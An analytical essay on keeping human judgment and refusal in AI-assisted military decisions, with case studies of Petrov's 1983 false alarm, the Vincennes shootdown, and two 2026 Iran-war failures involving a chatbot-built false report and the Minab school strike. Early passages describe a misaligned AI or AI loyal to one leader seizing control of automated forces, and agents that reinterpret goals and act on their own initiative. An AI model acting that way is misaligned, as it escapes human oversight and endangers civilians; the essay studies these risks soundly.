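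Automation also removes the people who could refuse an order. Armed drones directed by a pilot cannot hesitate as human wingmen can, and Torges expects software to take over the coordinating levels above them too. In the extreme case, one person commands a force that carries out every order. An enemy who hacked the top of the network, an insider planning a coup or a misaligned AI system could then control the whole force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders who can replace soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them no longer need human supporters to seize power.

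### Genuine orders and sound orders

Torges distinguishes two checks that a force can make before it acts. "Integrity of command" means acting only on genuine orders from someone with the authority to give them. "Soundness of command" means checking the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. If a president orders an attack on her own parliament, the order is genuine, so only a check on its soundness could stop it.

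The first check protects leaders' control from impostors, so they have good reason to want it. The second check limits their control, and Torges points out that they usually have to agree to it. The US government's recent instructions fit this pattern. President Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also calls for AI to be accountable, but software that respects the chain of command could still carry out a disastrous order from the top.

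There can be unselfish reasons to resist soundness checks. If each of the five people in the chain also wrongly blocked 2% of sound orders, about 10% of those orders would fail. An enemy who knew this might doubt a threat to retaliate. Refusal can also prolong a war, for example if a commander ignores an order to recall bombers or observe a ceasefire. Refusal is safest when doing nothing is less dangerous than obeying, as is usually the case with an order to launch nuclear weapons.

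Checks for illegality also miss some of the worst errors. Suppose the head of state in the blockade scenario orders a strike because she believes that the fuel trucks are launchers about to fire. A subordinate who has seen the same reports may think the order is lawful. To catch the mistake, someone would need separate access to the images and permission to object.

Torges's reasoning requires independent judgment at many points, and an AI system might supply it if a developer built the system to reject plainly unlawful orders. But the leader it would constrain could decline to install it or have it removed, while soldiers can refuse without anyone having to install that ability. Soldiers are also less likely than a thousand copies of one model to all fail to refuse at once.

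### Blame without control

The main objection to the argument from responsibility is that human involvement may only supply someone to blame. A duty officer might have 40 seconds to approve an alert and no way to see the sensor data behind it. If the alert is wrong, her name is on the approval, but she had neither the knowledge nor the real choice needed to be answerable for it. Filler describes commanders in such arrangements as "liability-bearing bottlenecks". Their superiors can plead that they knew too little about the system, so the blame falls on those below them. Renic quotes a report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often spent only 20 seconds on a target proposed by Lavender, just long enough to check that the target was male.

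More time would not help people who have let the system think for them. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, said that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

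Formal responsibility might even make people less careful. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a pessimistic view in which soldiers who can blame their software have less reason to prevent mistakes. It also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice. If that happens, the habit of following the software's advice will weaken both responsibility and the power to refuse, because people who no longer examine advice will rarely find grounds to reject it.

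### What AI agents leave for people to judge

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and chief ethics officer of the company BABL AI, raises a more radical objection in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. She argues that AI agents can leave human judgment without content. She focuses on language-model agents that combine battlefield data and manage operations, and argues that four of their most useful features also displace people: initiative, interpretation, pursuit of goals and memory.

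In the blockade scenario, suppose a commander tells an agent to watch the coast for signs that the rival is preparing to fire. The agent divides this goal into smaller ones, such as tracking launchers, and interprets "preparing" to mean that launchers have left their bases. When an image is blurred, it sends a drone on its own initiative without consulting an analyst. It may then accept a lower level of confidence because its memory includes a case where shade changed a vehicle's colour. Programmers can write rules about when to ask a person, but Davidovic notes that a language model would still have to interpret them.

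Davidovic argues that, at a minimum, human judgment must be part of what explains and justifies what happened. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi, which was supported by video. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the error. Davidovic argues that earlier design and testing can't supply the missing judgment because they are too remote once an agent has revised its goals and plans. She also thinks people couldn't follow so many steps in real time. They would need another AI agent to monitor the first, and would end up judging whether the agents were working properly instead of whether the target was right.

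The paper is about lethal targeting, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have got with such agents. Her conclusion is less secure for strategic decisions. If an agent reports a 95% chance of attack, the two leaders still choose differently because their thresholds differ, so their values help explain the outcome. But if the agent reports 99% because it discarded evidence that would have made both leaders wait, its selection of evidence explains the decision much better than either leader's judgment does.

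Leaders have always relied on evidence that others selected. Human advisers differ from AI systems in that a leader can question them about what they left out, and they can themselves be held responsible for it.

### Whether responsibility can survive delegation

Filler's main reply to these objections is that commanders remain responsible when they delegate. Under US Navy regulations, a captain answers for her ship even if she is asleep when it collides with another. The navy may relieve her of command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Porter likewise uses delegation to trace responsibility for an autonomous system's harms to the people behind it. Filler argues that any gap in accountability is an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and that the institution can close it.

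Kahn adds an example in which manual control would be harmful. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from US aircraft carriers because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible, so responsibility doesn't require a hand on the controls. But the navy has evidence from many launches and can learn quickly from any failure, while no leader can have that kind of evidence about software that warns of a nuclear attack.

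Filler accepts a limit of this sort. He holds that commanders must be able to foresee the effects of what they use, and that using a system they cannot reliably understand in its setting is neither ethical nor lawful. If Davidovic is right that agents revise their goals and reinterpret orders in ways nobody can predict, then Filler's rule would keep them out of such work. Whoever fielded them anyway would be to blame, which is fairer than blaming the duty officer who had 40 seconds.

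The argument from refusal can hold even when people do not fully understand an AI system. A soldier does not need to understand the system to know that an attack on parliament is unlawful. Honest errors are harder to recognize, because the person has to doubt the evidence itself, as Stanislav Petrov did when he judged a Soviet missile alarm to be false in 1983.

### What each argument asks of people

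Answerability requires an identifiable person who can examine the evidence, has a real alternative and will face consequences. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan writes that people need training, time, authority and institutional support to do more than approve recommendations. Renic would keep some "slack" in decisions about force so that leaders can weigh political, legal and moral concerns, even if that slows the decision. He also wants governments to test for the points where people can no longer exercise control. These demands may be impossible to meet with four minutes' warning. If so, the responsible decision has to come earlier, when someone chooses the system and sets its limits.

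Refusal requires several people between the order and the weapons, with different sources of information and protection from punishment when they object in good faith. The 2026 conference version of *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* proposes logging dissent and measuring how often people override the system. A log would help show who objected and whether anyone listened. The override rate is ambiguous by itself, because people might never override a system that is always right or one they have stopped checking.

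The two arguments can conflict. Giving one leader sole authority makes it clear who is responsible but removes a check on her mistakes, while requiring five approvals adds checks but lets each person blame the other four. A government could reduce this conflict by holding the leader responsible for the order and each subordinate responsible only for carrying out a plainly unlawful one. The arguments also differ on whether people must be present during the crisis. A leader can be responsible for a threshold she set last year if she could foresee how the software would apply it, but refusal is possible only if the order still has to pass through someone who can say no.

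## The 1983 Soviet false alarm and the 1988 downing of Iran Air 655

A person who can overrule a machine may be right or wrong to do so. The standard examples are two incidents from before modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. In July 1988 the crew of a US cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's computers held accurate data about its flight.

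### What Petrov saw

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel who spent most of his time refining the software of Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, and worked regular shifts at its control centre near Moscow. Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Relations with the United States were very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

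Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A second launch appeared a minute later, followed by three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov described this in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* and added that no rule limited how long he could think.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause. A single satellite was watching the US missile fields at a shallow angle, chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background sunlight. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor one after another, and the computer counted five launches.

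Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He had learned to expect hundreds, and he had no confirmation from telescopes or radar, according to Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). The lack of radar confirmation was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm. The satellites could give perhaps 30 minutes' warning and the ground radars only 15, so the radars would not have detected a real attack in its first minutes. Petrov later put the odds at 50/50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

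### How much an alarm should change the estimate

As in the blockade scenario, a single alarm proves little when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and the sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks and on 1% of nights without an attack. Over a million nights, the sensor would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

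Further evidence is easier to account for using odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. An alarm from this sensor has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and one alarm raises them to 99 to 9,999.

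If a second sensor with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise by another factor of 99. The odds are then 9,801 to 9,999, or a chance of about 50%. A third independent alarm would raise the chance to 99%.

A second alarm from the same satellite is much weaker evidence than the first, because whatever caused a false first alarm would probably cause another. If a real attack would produce a second alarm 99% of the time and sunlight on clouds would do so 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, and the chance of an attack rises from 0.98% to 1.08%.

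Petrov received five alerts. In a calculation with invented figures, treating them as independent puts the chance of an attack above 99.999%. If each alert after the first has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the chance is about 1.4%. An operator can therefore badly misjudge the chance of an attack by treating repeated alerts as independent confirmation, even when the sensor's accuracy is known.

The small number of missiles was also evidence against a real attack. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few, while a false alarm would almost always show so few, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of 20, to less than one in 1,000. This step depends on a theory about American strategy and leaves out the possibility that the United States had launched a few missiles by accident.

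If Petrov had started from a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, a single alarm would have raised it to 50%. He remembered the same odds, though he never described them as a calculation. Neither leader in the earlier example would have fired at 50%, because their thresholds were 90% and 98%.

Forden and colleagues report that from 1984 the Soviet Union apparently kept a backup satellite in a different orbit, so that it could always see the missile fields from two very different angles and sunlight could not blind both satellites at once. Agahi suggests that AI could help operators tell attacks from false alarms by combining data from several sensors. By the same reasoning, the benefit depends on whether those sensors fail for different reasons.

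### What Petrov reported, and how close the world came to war

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* says he did not report the warnings to his superiors. The Arms Control Association similarly reports that he later said he had refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Korducki writes that Petrov called his commanders and told them it was a false alarm. Forden and colleagues think the computer may already have sent the warnings to the General Staff, because Petrov's later account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information.

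The last two versions are compatible, and they give Petrov a more modest role than the legend does. He probably could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, but he could tell them he thought it was false, and he did so while his computer was indicating a real attack.

Whether he prevented a nuclear war depends on what those superiors would have done. According to the BBC, a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. In a television interview quoted by doc.surf, Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

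These judgements assume that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, and any of them might have recognised the error. If none had, the General Staff could have issued a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate, but the plan was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Forden and colleagues, however, wrote that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. On this evidence, Petrov more probably prevented a dangerous nuclear alert than a war, though he could not have known that at the time.

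Petrov's superiors did not reward him for it. He believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because they would otherwise have had to admit that the state had rushed a flawed system into service. Other officers could have concluded that it was safer to agree with the computer.

### What Aegis showed

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with civilian and military traffic. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

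Kahn and colleagues present the case as one of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis air-defence system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), draws on the ship's data tapes, which show that the plane climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, flew at about 380 knots and sent only one identification code, 6760, in the mode that civilian aircraft use.

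All of this was accurate, but Aegis did not use it to identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell a large plane from a small one. As the aircraft crossed the coast, one of them labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The civilian code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had used the same mode and sometimes flew along commercial routes. The crew therefore departed from correct measurements but did not reject a correct recommendation, because there was none.

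A separate readout on the ship also misled the crew by briefly showing a military code, 1100, that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but the readout did not follow the plane automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it picked up replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. Unusual atmospheric conditions probably carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. The main Aegis system never linked the code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14 and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

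### How the crew came to see a descending fighter

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time focused on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment flew across the control room. The large screens could not display altitude, so the crew had to read it from the text on a smaller console.

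In the last minute or so, a petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this at every opening on the internal radio circuit and ended up yelling. His own console would have shown the plane climbing. Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who already expects an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The report also allows for a simpler mistake, in which the petty officer may have called out the range, which really was falling, and others may have heard it as altitude.

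Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard on the circuit, their agreement added as little evidence as Petrov's second alert from the same satellite. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him and did not check it. He explained that he trusted the people making the reports and "had no reason to doubt them." Another officer stood up and suggested that the plane might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement continued.

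Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The tapes show the plane at that height only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

The mistake then went up the chain of command. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted each of them.

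### Whether the correct altitude would have saved the plane

Rogers gave many reasons for thinking the aircraft hostile, but most of them were almost as likely to be observed with an airliner as with a hostile aircraft. The plane did not answer radio warnings, but an airline pilot busy with take-off was probably not listening to the distress frequency. It was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide, so the plane was still inside it. The crew misread the plane's altitude, one of the few pieces of evidence that could have much changed the estimate of whether it was hostile. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that a plane had no hostile intent.

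The crew may also have started with too high an estimate of the chance that an unknown plane was military. In the month before the incident, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft or vessels, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. That experience could easily suggest that an unknown plane was probably military. But ships challenge contacts that already look suspicious, so the challenges didn't reflect overall air traffic, which included more than 1,700 commercial flights in a single week. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. The crew checked the timetable, but Flight 655 was running 27 minutes late.

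The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report may have been pivotal and censured the air-warfare officer for failing to verify it. Crowe disagreed and had the censure withdrawn. He argued that without the F-14 label the plane would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", and that it could have attacked even from 13,000 feet.

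The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the plane at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. He also considered its course, the lack of radar signals from it, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and past experience. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the plane was not flying towards his ship. Still, it shows that a commander with an accurate altitude could reach the right conclusion in the same few minutes.

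Rogers also had reason to set a low threshold for firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark. The navy then revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Remembering the Stark would have made the crew more worried about missing an attack relative to firing by mistake. With a low enough threshold, Rogers might have fired even at a plane he knew was climbing.

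The displays contributed to the error, although Time reported that the findings blamed the operators and not the machines. The screens hid the most useful number, and the separate readout supplied the false clue. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to both the displays and the psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

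Petrov was right to distrust the computer's conclusion, since always following the computer would have meant confirming an attack that was not happening. The Vincennes crew were wrong to depart from their computer's measurements, and a rule of trusting experienced people over their instruments would not have prevented that mistake, because the adviser did trust people over the instruments. Petrov knew the software's weaknesses and looked for reasons to doubt it, while the Vincennes crew were under fire and did not check a number in front of them. Those differences plausibly mattered, but two cases cannot show how often people in either position decide correctly.

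### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

Petrov's story is one of a few well-known nuclear false alarms. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a US warning computer, and President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sat up at night expecting to be dead within half an hour, according to an account reproduced by the National Security Archive. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled the start of an American attack. The Arms Control Association reports that President Boris Yeltsin said he activated his mobile nuclear command system in response.

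People eventually recognised each of these alarms as false. But no warning system has ever detected a real nuclear attack, so everyone who has dismissed such an alarm has been right, and an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have been right too. The cases are evidence that people can avoid acting on a false warning, but not evidence of whether the same people would recognise a true one.

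The Vincennes, by contrast, is famous because 290 people died. If the crew had misread the altitude and the plane had then turned away, there would have been no inquiry and probably no record of the error. The US Department of Defense report mentions a little-remembered near-disaster on 8 June 1988, when another American warship, the USS Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight and directed it to turn, which brought it dangerously close to a second airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the US embassy apologised.

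Cases in which leaders ignore good advice are especially likely to go unrecorded. Suppose a decision-support system correctly advises a leader to call her rival, she refuses, and the crisis ends anyway. Nobody has much reason to investigate, although her refusal may have made war more likely. If she rejects a recommendation to strike and peace follows, she may become a hero, even if the strike would have been limited and carried little danger.

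Both 1980s cases also involve people who departed from what a machine reported. These cases don't include the many occasions when people followed a machine and nothing happened, or those when they followed a wrong reading and were lucky. Without those occasions, nobody can calculate how often departing from the machine helps. Experiments such as the one Kahn and colleagues ran with West Point cadets avoid this problem because the researchers record every answer.

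## Two intelligence failures in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Two intelligence failures in that war involved both AI and people who made the final decisions. In the first, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with a chatbot. Boarding the ship would have been a strategic decision because it risked conflict with China. In the second, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, that a military database still listed as a naval facility. The strike was a targeting decision, but it is relevant to what happens to human review when a force strikes about 1,000 targets in a day.

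### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Nearly everything public about the ship comes from one CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September and citing four unnamed sources.

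The author was an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, headquartered in Hawaii, who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's account that the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence" and got the cargo wrong. Open-source intelligence is publicly available information, and signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

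All four sources said the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with a third source, said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the chatbot's mistake. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

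One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the safer prediction that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

### What CNN could not establish

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The cargo might have included equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, in which case the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from accurate information, or the manifest might have listed nothing resembling a nuclear component. Several outlets called the error a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact, but the public evidence fits either explanation.

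CNN also could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its use of secret intercepts suggests a system on a classified network, unless the analyst typed classified material into a public one. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because an official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also aims to give leading American models to three million military and civilian staff at every classification level.

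It is also unclear what made officials re-examine the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the error, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and officials re-examined it. If the rules required a review before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late. If the review happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report might get through.

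Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment. US Central Command, Admiral Cooper's headquarters, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). China's state-run *Global Times* published analysts' reactions in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026). Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that China and the United States need ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and that they could set these up without sharing algorithms or military models.

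### Where a person could have caught the mistake

The analyst had the earliest and easiest opportunity to check the chatbot's answer. The answer was a claim about what certain documents contained, so the analyst could have asked which line of the manifest or which intercept mentioned the components, and then read it. Torres (2026) writes in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* that the analyst circulated the findings without further verification. Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody has published the analyst's own account, and the analyst may have had other reasons for not checking. According to TechSpot, analysts face growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster.

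Writing the report was another chance to notice the problem, because an analyst who has to explain in their own words how they know something may discover that they don't. This analyst left the writing to software, which could improve the wording without adding evidence. A supervisor may also have approved the report before it went out, although the public accounts do not mention one.

The people who received the report could have asked where the claim came from and whether another agency had reached it independently. Many of them probably had only the document to go by, because the analyst worked for a Pacific command and the ship was in the Middle East. If ten offices read the same report, they still have only one piece of evidence, just as Petrov did when he received five alerts from one satellite.

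Planners and commanders acted next. They can recall aircraft, but they cannot undo a boarding once armed Americans are on a Chinese ship, so a boarding should require stronger evidence. Officials did look more closely before any boarding. Otherwise, the last check would have been the boarding party opening the cargo. The party might well have found the truth, but only after an act that could have started a conflict.

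People passed the error on at several points before others caught it. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable and staff to use appropriate judgment (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). But CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Its sources also said that similar errors had happened before. In May, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, was among the senior officers urging caution about AI (AP, 2026, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*).

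### How a standard report hides uncertainty

Schuler suggests that the report's familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers had some reason to trust that format, because until recently someone who could write a convincing intelligence report had usually had training and had spent time with the sources. A language model can produce the same headings and careful phrasing in seconds from a claim that nobody has examined.

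A calculation with invented figures shows how far this could mislead a commander. Suppose that 95% of reports are right when an analyst has checked the sources, and 60% when no one has. If analysts check 98 of every 100 reports, about 94% of all reports will be right. If AI lets analysts write so many more reports that they check only half, the share falls to about 78%. A commander who has used reports in this format for years would still expect 94%. If she requires 90% confidence before a boarding, she will approve one based on reports that fall short of that threshold.

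Combining sources can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a public shipping record links a vessel to a company that once sold parts to a nuclear programme, and a crew member mentions "sensitive equipment" in a secret intercept. Both items could be accurate, but a chatbot might combine them into "the ship is carrying nuclear components", a claim that neither contains. If the analyst's report then cites signals intelligence, readers may assume that the United States overheard someone talking about nuclear components. They would have to see the two items separately to notice the gap, and many may not have access to the intercept.

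A more honest report on this invented ship would have read: "A chatbot inferred from two indirect items that the cargo may be nuclear. Nobody has confirmed this." That version would probably have led to a request for more information. Schneider noted that bad analysts left out such uncertainty before AI too, but an analyst who wrote the report by hand would at least have known which parts were inference. An analyst who received the combined answer from a chatbot may not have known there was any uncertainty to report.

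Research on chatbots helps explain the analyst's behaviour better than the commanders'. Defense One (2026) describes a study from Wharton, a business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". But the commanders who prepared to board the ship apparently did not know they were relying on a chatbot. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have helped little unless someone had told them AI was involved.

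### The school in Minab

The Minab strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February, the first day of the war. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the fullest account of the cause, an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

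The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, identified long-standing problems with the system in 2020. When journalists asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both MIDB and MARS, did not address them directly. Its spokesperson said instead that its analysts' work is thorough.

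US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Shanahan, who led Project Maven before he became a critic of careless military AI, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

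None of these faults required AI. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

### Disputes over the deaths and over AI's part

Published death tolls range from more than 150 to about 180. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and Keating both give more than 150. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 civilian deaths, and TechSpot gives the same number. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* puts the toll at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The Decoder's estimate of 120 covers only children, so it may not conflict with the others.

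The Pentagon could settle some of the disputes about the cause by publishing its findings. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but by July it had not released the results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

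The accounts of AI's role seem to contradict one another. Admiral Cooper said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. TechSpot writes that AI targeting based on outdated information may have contributed. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

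Most of these statements could be true together. If Maven correctly displayed a false entry from the target database, the software worked as designed and the fault lay with the people who maintained the data. AI could still have contributed by helping the military strike so many places at once that nobody looked closely at this one. To find out, investigators would need to know whether Maven proposed the building or planners had already chosen it, and what the person who approved the strike saw.

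Reports differ on how many targets came from software. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If the second account is right, people may have chosen many of that day's targets without the software, possibly including the school.

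### How much time there was to check

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. That figure is often the most striking part of the story, but it describes the pace of the strikes and not how long anyone looked at the school. Reviewers can work in parallel, and they can start before the war does. The average time for each target is

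time per target = number of reviewers × hours each works / number of targets

If 20 reviewers, the size of the Maven cell described earlier, each worked 12 hours, they would average 14.4 minutes per target. If the same 20 people had worked eight hours a day for 20 days before the war, they would have had 3.2 hours per target. The school was a fixed target that didn't have to be hit within minutes, and Central Command had reviewed targets in advance. The public evidence doesn't show how many people took part or how long they spent.

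A basic check would also have taken little time. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Even checking 1,000 places by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 33 hours, or one working day for four or five people. The check would have helped only if the map showed the school, but the short time required weakens the claim that speed alone made the error impossible to find.

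Reviewers needed newer information as well as more time. Someone who looked only at the official database could have spent three hours on an entry for a naval facility and still reasonably approved it, because the entry had seven-year-old images and no sign of the 2019 note.

Scale still matters, because the number of mistakes grows with the number of targets. Suppose that one target in 100 is actually a civilian building, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these. A campaign of 100 strikes would then usually hit no civilian buildings, while a campaign of 1,000 would hit one on average. Striking all 1,000 targets on one day also removes the chance to learn from a mistake. At 50 targets a day, commanders who discovered that they had hit a school could stop and check the rest of the list. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites people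 involved in the internal investigation who said US officials knew within hours that their forces were responsible for the Minab strike. By then, many of the first day's other strikes may already have taken place.

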